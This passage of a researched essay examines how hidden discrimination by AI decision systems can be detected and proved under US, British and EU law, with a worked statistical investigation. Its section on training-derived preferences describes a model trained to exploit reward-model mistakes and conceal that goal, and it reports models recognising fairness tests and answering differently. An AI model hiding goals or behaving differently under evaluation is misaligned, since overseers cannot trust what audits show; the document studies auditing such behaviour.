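The proxy for race was obvious, since the prompt stated the minority share of the neighbourhood's population. The neighbourhoods' relative incomes could differ slightly, so race may not explain every changed decision. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up did not reliably close the gap, and in some conditions it widened it. A lender could therefore show a prompt that forbids discrimination and still be running a system that discriminates.

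Wording elsewhere in the prompt can also matter, although the following result should be interpreted with care. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate how well a job suited a candidate from 1 to 10. Compared with job adverts that welcomed applicants from all backgrounds, adverts that stressed "seamless cultural fit" and polish lowered the average rating by 2.2 points for Black candidates and 1.0 for white candidates. The researchers describe this as a penalty on non-white candidates.

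The average scores support a different reading. Under the cultural-fit adverts, Black candidates averaged 6.25 and white candidates 6.16. Under the welcoming adverts, white candidates were 1.3 points behind. The coded wording mostly removed an advantage for Black candidates that the welcoming wording had created. Whether an employer's choice of wording looks like discrimination here depends on which advert is treated as neutral.

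### Preferences that come from training

A preference acquired in training is harder to find than a written instruction. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues tested whether investigators could detect such a preference. They trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of pleasing the scoring system used in training, including by exploiting that system's mistakes. For example, the model put chocolate into recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favoured chocolate. It did not admit to the goal when asked.

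Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three had its internal settings and training data, and all three found the goal using a mixture of searching the data, examining the internals and prompting the model for odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send messages and read the answers, as an ordinary customer can, and it did not find the goal. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure may be partly due to the team itself.

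A later benchmark, AuditBench (2026), contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts, rather than tools that examined the model's internals. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent. Access to a model's internals therefore does not guarantee that an auditor will find a hidden behaviour, and outside testing can work if the tester asks enough different questions.

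Neither project focused on discrimination, and a preference about applicants could be harder to spot than chocolate in a recipe. An odd ingredient is noticeable in a single recipe, but a rejected application looks like any other until somebody compares many of them. However, an investigator of a hiring system knows which traits to test, whereas the four teams did not know what they were looking for.

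Screening the training data beforehand is not a complete safeguard either, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening. A preference can also come from training without anyone having wanted it. As its title indicates, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* connects the effects it measured to the stage of training meant to make models helpful and safe. An operator who has fine-tuned a model can therefore say that a bias was there when the model arrived, and may be right. Running the same paired tests on the model before and after the fine-tuning would do much to settle whether that is true.

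### When the test affects the verdict

Paired tests worked well on St George's program and iTutorGroup's software, where a fixed rule gave the same answer each time. With a language model, how the investigator asks can affect the answer about as much as the trait being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests concerned job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in names that suggested race and sex. Depending on the request, the models scored each person, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four candidates.

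Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons between groups. If there were no real differences, a test with a one-in-20 false alarm rate would be expected to give about two false alarms in 36 comparisons. After they corrected for this, none of the differences was statistically significant.

A finding of "no difference" means little if the test could not have detected one, so the researchers checked their method by adding artificial gaps to the rankings of patients. They measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48. They measured a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error ran from −0.07 to 0.22, which includes zero. The method reliably detected gaps of 0.25 or more, but the gaps from earlier research that they wanted to check were below 0.1. To examine gaps that small in hiring, they had to collect many more rankings, and even then they could rule out a ranking penalty of the published size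 only for hiring.

For this check, the researchers altered the results, not the models. It tested whether their statistics could find a gap in the data, but not whether examining a model with a planted preference would reveal that preference.

The ranking depended on the order of the list as well as on the names. The candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, or 0.094 times the typical spread of results. The largest difference between groups was 0.049 on the same scale, but the margins of error overlap, so it is safest to conclude that the two effects were of similar size. An investigator who always lists the white candidate first could mistake a bias towards the top of the list for a bias against Black candidates. Shuffling the order solves this problem.

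A harder problem is that the models could detect when they were being tested. When four candidates had files that were identical except for their names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked later what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race. When the files varied in quality, as real ones do, the models volunteered that explanation only 2 per cent of the time and ranked the candidates instead of tying them.

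Other teams have found differences where Vohra and Ravikiran did not. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* summarises paired tests in which 11 models rated women and minority candidates slightly higher than white men. That result held when the researchers changed the prompt or removed the interview transcripts. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited older and newer models and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed in the newer ones. These differences probably come partly from the models and partly from the tests.

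For hidden discrimination, the most important limit of these experiments is that the researchers all wrote their own prompts. They tested the model an operator might buy, not the system the operator runs. A model could pass every test and still discriminate because of an operator's system prompt.

### What each kind of access reveals

An outsider who can send a system enough realistic applications can show from its outputs alone that it treats two groups differently, but she should not expect its explanations to reveal why. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Explanations are more useful when she compares those given for two versions of the same application. Agarwal and colleagues found that when a model refused both versions of a mortgage application,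 it usually listed more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. This was true even of the Mistral model, whose decisions hardly differed between versions. Applicants given more faults to correct have a harder time reapplying, and a count of refusals would not show this.

The prompt is the best evidence of what an operator wanted. It showed what the officials had asked ChatGPT about the humanities grants, and a memo like those in the interview experiment would show what an employer had asked for. An investigator needs every layer of the prompt, including any the vendor wrote, as it stood on the day of the decision. She can then rerun the system without a suspicious sentence and measure the change. A prompt with no biased instructions proves less, because the model may be biased without them, or the operator may have chosen that model after seeing how others behaved.

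Access to a model's internals can show whether a decision depended on race even when nobody mentioned it. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged the lists for descriptions of Black people and of white people, and used the difference between the averages as a measure of how strongly a text suggested either race. They then set that measure to the midpoint for every candidate, by the formula

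v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v is the list of numbers, u is the direction that separates the two groups, v · u is the candidate's position along it and b is the midpoint. If the groups average 3 and 7, the midpoint is 5, and a candidate at 7 is moved down by 2 while the rest of the list stays the same. They did the same for sex.

The gaps shrank to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. The method also worked when a CV's only racial clue was a link to a historically Black college. If removing race from the calculation closes a gap, that is good evidence that race was causing it. A related measure could test an employer's claim that its model picked the most expert people. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that the candidates Llama 3 rejected often scored higher on its own internal measure of expertise than those it accepted. An employer using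 Llama 3 would therefore find that claim hard to defend, although the mismatch might only mean that the model was bad at the job. Investigators can run these tests only with access to the model's internal settings, which the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish.

An investigator can use the training data to trace where a preference came from, for example if the fine-tuning examples include rejections of qualified members of one group. To find out whether someone selected those examples deliberately or copied past decisions in good faith, the investigator also needs emails, drafts and interviews with the people who chose them.

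## Laws that require proof of intent and laws that do not

An investigator who never obtains those emails may still be able to show that a model rejects one group far more often than another. Whether that is enough to win depends on which law the victims can use. Of the two landlords who bought the same screening software, one wanted to keep out an ethnic group and the other gave no thought to who lived where. Under a law that requires proof of intent, the first landlord can win by hiding his motive, because the court then cannot tell him from the second. Under a law against disparate impact, an applicant can challenge either landlord without proving intent. She only has to show that the weight on addresses harms her group, and the landlord must then justify it.

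Hiding his motive still helps the first landlord a little. He can offer a business reason that wasn't his real one, and he may pay less if he loses. Under Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, a worker who wins a disparate impact claim can get a job or lost wages, but only a worker who proves intent can get damages for distress or punitive damages.

### The American effects rule

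The disparate impact rule dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones. The trial court found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement had a significant connection to doing the job well. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, as Scott (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees employment law, reminded the EEOC in a letter.

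A disparate-impact claim now has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the same purpose as well and harm the group less. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional discrimination by government, so the scholars who lost humanities grants could not have won their equal-protection claim on unequal results alone.

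### The federal retreat since April 2025

President Trump signed an executive order on 23 April 2025 that aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending lawsuits and court settlements that relied on the theory. A president cannot repeal an Act of Congress, so the agencies have since worked on the things they control, their own regulations and their choice of cases.

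The Justice Department acted first on Title VI, the law against race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. A final rule published on 10 December 2025 removed the disparate impact provisions from the department's Title VI regulations. Private citizens had been unable to sue under those provisions since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so only the government could enforce them. If a police force funded by the department buys software that harms one group more than others, nobody can now use those regulations against it without proving intent.

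In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule on 22 April 2026 stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Husch Blackwell, a law firm, reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective 21 July. Mortgages are largely unaffected because the Fair Housing Act covers them too. LexBlog (2026) lists credit cards, personal loans and most car finance among the areas where the change matters most. The change also affects unsecured student loans like Earnest's, but Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest under the state's consumer protection law, which a federal credit rule does not alter.

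Two advocacy groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, have sued the bureau. The other plaintiffs include firms that help lenders detect bias in credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). No decision in the case appears to be public.

The housing department, HUD, has gone less far. On 14 January 2026 it proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulations and leave the standard to the courts. The repeal was still a proposal in late April, when *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) described it, and no final rule appears to have followed. Tenants could still sue after a final repeal, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but they would lose HUD's written test for deciding those claims.

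EEOC chair Andrea Lucas announced on 20 May 2025 that the agency would no longer investigate or litigate over neutral practices with unequal outcomes. She then asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's interpretation of the rule was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, answered on 9 June 2026 that it was not. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) summarises the opinion, which does not have the force of law. Workers and state agencies can still sue under Title VII over neutral practices with unequal outcomes, and employers can still lose. In July the EEOC planned to rescind its guidelines on hiring tests but had not yet done so, according to the law firm Ogletree.

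The commission also voted 2–1 on 21 July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex (Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*). If the proposal becomes final, private plaintiffs will need another way to show a disparity.

### Quotas

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the critics' case at length. Critics argue that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to track how many people it selects from each group and adjust those numbers. The office's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a written promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*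 (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself intentional discrimination.

A rule against discriminatory effects is meant to catch hidden discrimination, but it can also tempt employers to discriminate in secret. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a group's selection rate is generally a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose 100 white and 40 Black people apply for 64 jobs, and a test selects 50 white applicants and 14 Black ones. The rates are 50 and 35 per cent, a ratio of 70 per cent. The employer could pay for a study to show that the test predicts performance. Or it could quietly give two of the jobs to Black applicants with lower scores, which would change the rates to 48 and 40 per cent and raise the ratio to 83 per cent. This would cost the employer nothing, but it would be illegal, and the two white applicants who lost the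 jobs would never know why.

Defenders reply that the law already forbids that shortcut. Congress banned adjusting test scores by race in the same 1991 Act, and an employer can keep a test that predicts performance. It is hard to tell how many employers take the shortcut anyway, because those who do have as much reason to hide it as anyone else who discriminates.

The office would keep the disparate impact rule as a tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase it takes from Justice Antonin Scalia, but would allow liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intent. An employer would need to show only that its practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. The worker would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative existed.

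*Griggs* is a good test of this proposal. According to the office's own footnotes, Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect. The trial court saw this evidence and still found no intent. The office cites this history to argue that *Griggs* always involved a serious risk of deliberate discrimination. A defender of the rule could reply that it shows a court can miss a motive even when the timing strongly suggests one, and that the workers won only because they did not have to prove intent. The office also wants courts to presume that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job. Duke Power used both kinds of requirement, so on the office's reading the company would start with an advantage.

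The low bar for a business reason matters even more with software. Training selects inputs because they predict something, so almost any input in a working model is at least "helpful". The office's reading would help the kind of employer Barocas and Selbst feared, who picks a proxy out of prejudice and defends it as a predictor.

Its third condition is more useful against a hidden motive. If a lender could predict default equally well from savings, at no extra cost, but insists on using postcodes, the best explanation may be that it wants the disparity that postcodes produce. The office reasons similarly, saying that refusing a free alternative suggests a pretext. But to prove that an alternative works as well, a rejected borrower needs the lender's data or something close to it, which is hard to get. The office would also have judges dismiss claims early if they do not plausibly show what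 caused the disparity.

### The charge of hidden discrimination from the other side

Opponents of diversity programmes also accuse organisations of hiding race behind neutral criteria. In July 2025 the Attorney General, Pam Bondi, issued guidance warning organisations that receive federal money against "unlawful proxies". Her examples included asking job applicants to show "cultural competence" or "lived experience" in ways that effectively assess their race, and recruiting in particular places or institutions chosen mainly for their racial make-up. The guidance describes its best practices as non-binding suggestions, but an organisation that depends on federal grants has reason to follow them.

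A university that recruits in certain districts because Black families live there is choosing places for their racial make-up, as a landlord who redlines does, so the complaint against it is in principle the same one that tenants make about redlining. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the broad view that a neutral step taken to alter racial balance is intentional discrimination against whichever group ends up with a smaller share.

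Courts have not gone that far. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam in 2020 and reserved places for the strongest pupils at each middle school. The share of offers to Asian American applicants fell from 73 to 54 per cent. Parents argued that the school board had wanted this result. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case over Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which the office cites. The Court had also said in its 2015 housing decision that authorities may use race-neutral tools to foster diversity. Defenders of such tools argue that widening a pool of candidates differs from shutting people out. Critics reply that when places are limited, widening the pool for some reduces the chances of others.

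This argument creates a problem for honest operators. An employer that tests its model, finds a racial gap and switches to a less discriminatory alternative has made a neutral change because of race. Under the office's broad principle, a white applicant who would have done better under the old model might call the switch intentional discrimination. An employer that never tested has made no such choice, so the doctrine meant to expose secret racial balancing may give operators another reason not to test.

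### States that require intent and states that do not

Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a firm that fixes a violation within 60 days of being notified can avoid a lawsuit. A landlord who had secretly instructed his software to discriminate could therefore escape one by removing the instruction after he was notified. Texas's older employment law still allows workers to bring disparate impact claims, so the intent requirement matters most outside employment.

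Illinois does not require proof that an employer intended to discriminate. Since January 2026 it has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, and it bans using postcodes as a proxy for a protected trait. California's civil-rights regulations on automated hiring, in effect since October 2025, cover disparate impact, require employers to keep the relevant data for four years and let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias. In December 2025 New Jersey's civil-rights agency adopted rules that explain how disparate impact claims work in employment, housing and lending, including claims over automated tools.

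Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and operators to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful effects. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, effective from 1 January 2027, that removes this duty. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the replacement also drops the requirements for impact assessments and reports to the state's attorney general. People who receive an adverse decision can still correct inaccurate personal data, but the new law does not require operators to look for unequal results. A disparate impact claim would have to rest on the state's ordinary discrimination laws.

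Some states have promised to make up for the federal retreat. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). So the law that someone hiding discrimination has to worry about now depends heavily on the state.

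### Europe and Britain

European Union directives and Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbid both direct and indirect discrimination, and neither form requires a bad motive. In the leading British example, Eastleigh Borough Council let people of state pension age swim free when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he paid 75 pence. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but in 1990 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was direct sex discrimination because the pension age itself depended on sex. The same approach allowed the Commission for Racial Equality to find direct discrimination at St George's without deciding whether Franglen disliked anyone.

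Motive can still matter. Pension age divided people exactly by sex within the relevant age range, but when a proxy matches a protected trait only roughly, as an address does, a British court asks why the decision-maker used it. The first landlord could then try to hide his reason. But if the applicant proves facts that suggest discrimination, he must prove that there was none. She can also claim indirect discrimination.

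In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's top court applied similar reasoning to a practice that covered a whole neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company fixed its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where customers could not read them, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said that residents tampered with meters. The court held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain, since the measure harmed her along with her neighbours. The practice was direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin, and otherwise indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it.

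British law lets an employer justify indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination by race or sex has no general defence, only narrow exceptions, such as for a job that genuinely requires someone of one sex. Age is treated differently from most other characteristics, since an employer may justify even direct age discrimination if it uses proportionate means to achieve a legitimate aim. A British employer using the rule alleged against iTutorGroup could therefore have tried to defend an age limit for tutors, but not a lower limit for women than for men.

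An operator can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it used proportionate means to pursue a legitimate aim. Collecting the rent is a legitimate aim, but the landlord must also show that his address score helps him do it and that nothing less harmful, such as checking applicants' rent records, would work as well. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's test, the applicant would instead have to prove that the alternative was equally good. Intent does affect the remedy in Britain, where a tribunal that finds unintentional indirect discrimination must consider other remedies before it awards money. The EU's AI Act adds rules on records and access for high-risk systems but leaves these standards in place.

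### Whether a vendor has to answer

A claim under any of these rules needs a defendant. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to take in and screen applications. He says every application failed, including one rejected at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

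Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the discrimination laws apply to employers. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). The federal laws define an employer to include its agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers give it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, even if the vendor uses software to do it.

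At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically black college, and employers that use the tool without knowing this. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin observed that if the vendor was not liable either, apparently nobody would be. She thought Congress had closed this accountability gap by including agents in the law.

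Judge Lin also gave an example of a vendor that would not be liable. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in choosing. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do more than apply an employer's criteria by rote. Language models are hard to place between these examples. If an employer instructs a model to avoid recent immigrants, the model applies the employer's criterion, as a spreadsheet would, but it also determines which applicants fit. Lin's ruling does not settle whether the model's vendor would be an agent.

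The ruling also shows how an intent requirement can block a plaintiff who has seen only the rejections. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted the result, and knowing about a disparity is not enough. She let his disparate impact claims go ahead and said he could ask to restore the others if the evidence-gathering stage revealed intent. Without the disparate impact claims, the case would not have reached that stage. This seems to be the best argument for disparate impact liability, because it would appeal even to someone who thinks only deliberate discrimination is wrong.

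In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday then argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims, as two appeals courts have held. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also allowed claims under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that she held that a vendor is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

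The two sides now dispute whether applicants can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's 10 November filings. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the great majority of the 15,000 applicants. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

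The comparison is weak evidence because most job applications fail everywhere, so the same kinds of outcome would be likely even if the software lowered older people's chances. Rejection rates by age would be better evidence, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Workday's first point is stronger, because someone the software never scored has no claim over the score. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

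In August 2019, HUD proposed protecting landlords who relied on algorithms from disparate impact claims. A landlord could have defeated a claim by showing that a recognised outside firm had produced the model and chosen its inputs and methods, and that the landlord was using it as intended. HUD reasoned that the victim should sue the model's designer, since a landlord may not know what is in the model. It dropped the plan in 2020.

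The reasoning works only if the designer is liable, and judges have disagreed about that. In July 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts let voucher holders sue SafeRent, which scored prospective tenants, and the company later settled for about $2.3 million. The same month a federal judge in Connecticut held that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic, which screened applicants' criminal records, because landlords made the decisions. If the 2019 defence had become law, a tenant whose judge agreed with the Connecticut ruling could have lost against the landlord because the vendor built the model, and against the vendor because the landlord used it.

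Two states have passed laws against avoiding responsibility in this way. Colorado's new law stops developers and operators from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). McMahon reached much the same result against the federal government without a special law when she refused to let officials blame ChatGPT.

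## How an enforcement agency could prove intent

The EEOC has stopped bringing disparate impact cases, and Texas's attorney general must show intent under the state's AI law. Agencies seldom get a confession, so both need ways to infer intent from other evidence. American courts often use a list of relevant kinds of evidence from the Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). The case concerned a vote on land use, but a software system can leave a record that corresponds to each item on the list.

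### The evidence the Court listed

Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago, had about 64,000 residents in 1970, of whom 27 were Black. A non-profit developer asked the village to rezone a plot for 190 subsidised homes, which would probably have been racially integrated. The village board refused by six votes to one. Minorities made up 18 per cent of the Chicago area's population but 40 per cent of the income groups eligible for the homes, so the refusal arguably affected them disproportionately.

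The Court held that this was not enough. The challengers had to show that a discriminatory purpose was a motivating factor, though not necessarily the only or main one. The Court then listed some of the kinds of evidence that could show such a purpose.

| Evidence | What the Court saw in Arlington Heights | What an AI system may leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The refusal arguably hurt minorities more | Pass rates by group for each version |
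| Background | Single-family zoning since 1959 | Old complaints and audits, and the rules or models that the system replaced |
| Sequence of events | No sudden change when the village heard of the project | Dated changes to prompts, inputs and cut-offs, alongside emails from the same week |
| Departures from normal practice | The usual procedure, with two extra hearings, though nobody consulted the village planner | Skipped tests, missing approvals, a model that fails the firm's own criteria |
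| Recorded statements | Minutes almost entirely about zoning | Prompts, code comments, test reports, messages between operator and vendor |

In Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp. (1977), timing weighed heavily in the village's favor because it had zoned the land for single-family houses long before the developer arrived. The Court said it would have had "a far different case" if the village had imposed that restriction on learning of the integrated project. A version history, the log that software teams keep of their changes, can show to the minute when a firm changed its decision system. Suppose a firm raised its cut-off score from 60 to 70 the day after a report showed that many older applicants scored between the two. The timing would suggest that the firm meant to exclude them, something the cut-off alone would not show.

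The Court also counted decisions that go against the decision-maker's usual criteria as evidence of intent. It cited a case from Lawton, Oklahoma, where the city refused to rezone a former school site for dense housing. All the land around it already had that zoning, and the present and former planning directors saw no planning reason for the refusal. A firm that had always bought the most accurate model would look similar if it then bought a less accurate one that passed fewer older people, and its own data scientists could give no technical reason for the choice.

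A private operator is in some ways easier to investigate than a village board. The trial judge did not let lawyers ask board members why they voted as they did, and the Supreme Court noted that courts usually avoid asking lawmakers and officials about their motives. A recruitment manager has no such protection and can be asked about motives under oath.

Even after an agency proves a discriminatory motive, the defendant may still have a defense. In Arlington Heights, the Supreme Court said that the village could still have won by proving that it would have made the same decision without that motive. When software made the decision, an investigator can test this defense by rerunning the software without the biased sentence in its prompt, which is impossible with a board's vote.

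### A worked investigation

Suppose a courier firm uses a vendor's software to screen driver applicants. The form asks for the last ten years of work and the year the applicant left school, but not a date of birth. A rejected man of 52 complains to the EEOC. The agency estimates ages from the school-leaving years and finds that 120 of 1,000 applicants over 40 passed the screening, compared with 300 of 1,000 younger ones.

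The pass rates are 12 and 30 per cent, a ratio of 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40, which is half the threshold of the four-fifths guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The guideline does not cover age, so here it is only a familiar benchmark. It may soon be rescinded, though the ratio would remain useful without it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its plan to rescind the guideline to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reports a projected effective date of January 2027.

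The agency next asks whether chance could explain the gap. Overall, 420 of the 2,000 applicants passed, or 21 per cent. If age made no difference, the gap between two groups of 1,000 would usually be within a couple of percentage points of zero. The z statistic divides the actual gap by its typical chance variation:

z = (0.30 − 0.12) / √(0.21 × 0.79 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.18 / 0.0182 ≈ 9.9

Courts have generally become suspicious at two or three standard deviations, and chance would almost never produce 9.9. The ratio alone could not have shown this. If three of 25 older applicants and six of 20 younger ones had passed, the rates and the ratio would be the same, but z would be only 1.5. Under the guideline, a low ratio may not count as adverse impact when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.80 may count if the difference is significant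 both statistically and in practice.

So far the agency has proved that the software passes older applicants much less often and that this is not a coincidence, but not that age is the reason. Older applicants might have less recent driving experience or more often want shifts the firm does not offer.

To separate these explanations, the agency runs a paired test. It randomly selects 400 applications from people over 40 and copies each one, changing only the school-leaving year so that the applicant seems to be under 40. It then runs both versions through the same system.

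| | Younger version passes | Younger version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Older version passes | 44 | 4 |
| Older version fails | 60 | 292 |

In 336 pairs both versions got the same result, and those pairs give no information about which version the system prefers. The other 64 should split about evenly if the year made no difference, but they split 60 to 4. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results, measures how lopsided this is:

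(60 − 4)² / (60 + 4) = 3,136 / 64 = 49

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than one time in 20, and 49 is far above that. The older versions passed 48 times (12 per cent) and the younger ones 104 times (26 per cent), so changing one date raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. The original gap was 18 points, so most of it came from the date. The other 4 points may reflect real differences between the applicants or sampling error, since the 14-point estimate could be off by about 4 points either way.

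If changing only an applicant's apparent age changes the system's decision, that is strong evidence that age caused it. This evidence is very useful because the Supreme Court held in 2009 that a worker who claims intentional discrimination under the federal age law must prove that age made the difference to the decision. But the test does not show that anyone wanted the result. A model trained on the choices of managers who preferred recent school-leavers would behave the same way, and so might a vendor's default setting that nobody at the firm had examined.

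The agency could argue that a system that reacts to apparent age treats people worse because of age, whatever its owners wanted. The firm would reply that the year stands for something else, such as how recently the applicant studied. That reply has some legal support, because the Supreme Court held in 1993 that an employer who acts on years of service does not necessarily act on age.

Statistics showing unequal results help to prove intent. Even the Office of Legal Counsel, which rejects liability for unequal results alone, accepts them as one factor a court may use to infer intent. They are particularly useful in cases that accuse an employer of a pattern of deliberate discrimination, where they may establish an initial case when combined with other facts and individual experiences.

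### The records that would show a motive

The courier firm's version history might show that the school-leaving year had almost no weight until 3 March, when the vendor raised it. Two days earlier, the head of recruitment had emailed the vendor to say that the new drivers were too old for the brand and to ask for a fix. After the change, the pass rate for applicants over 40 fell from 27 to 12 per cent. The email shows the motive, the version history connects that motive to the change, and the paired test shows how the change affected individual applicants. A civil court has to find only that intent is more likely than not, and this evidence should be ample.

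But the same statistics would also be consistent with the vendor retraining its model for all its customers on 3 March without anyone at the courier firm noticing. That would be careless, but it would not be intentional discrimination.

Suppose that on 10 March the vendor gave the head of recruitment a test report showing the gap, and he did nothing. The report would prove only that he knowingly tolerated the gap, which does not meet the 1979 test for intent. His inaction would be much stronger evidence of motive if he had a free way to close the gap.

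To protect these records, the agency would be sensible to run any tests it can before contacting the firm, then order the firm and the vendor to preserve everything, and only then ask for documents. If someone later deletes emails to keep them from the agency, a court can presume that the emails were damaging. In the humanities case, officials' Signal messages disappeared, but the plaintiffs could not prove that the purpose was to keep them out of the case.

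If a preference came from training, the agency would also need the training examples and their history, or the kind of access to the model's internals that let Karvonen and Marks measure racial signals.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) starts from a computer science finding called model multiplicity. A prediction problem almost always has several models that perform equally well but can differ in their predictions for one person and in their effects on whole groups. A firm can therefore often avoid a harmful gap between groups with little loss of performance, but it will not discover this if it trains only one model.

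A search begins with a business goal and a way to measure it. The courier firm might want drivers who stay for at least a year. Its engineers train many models, varying the inputs, the settings and the random starting point. They test each model on people whose records they did not use in training, and note its accuracy and its pass rates by group. They discard the models that predict clearly worse than the best one, and from the rest they choose the model with the smallest gap in pass rates between groups. Suppose three of the models look like this, each with a cut-off that passes 420 of the 2,000 applicants.

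| Model | Correct predictions for 2,000 past recruits | Over-40s who pass | Younger applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in use | 1,624 | 12% | 30% | 0.40 |
| B | 1,620 | 19% | 23% | 0.83 |
| C | 1,540 | 20% | 22% | 0.91 |

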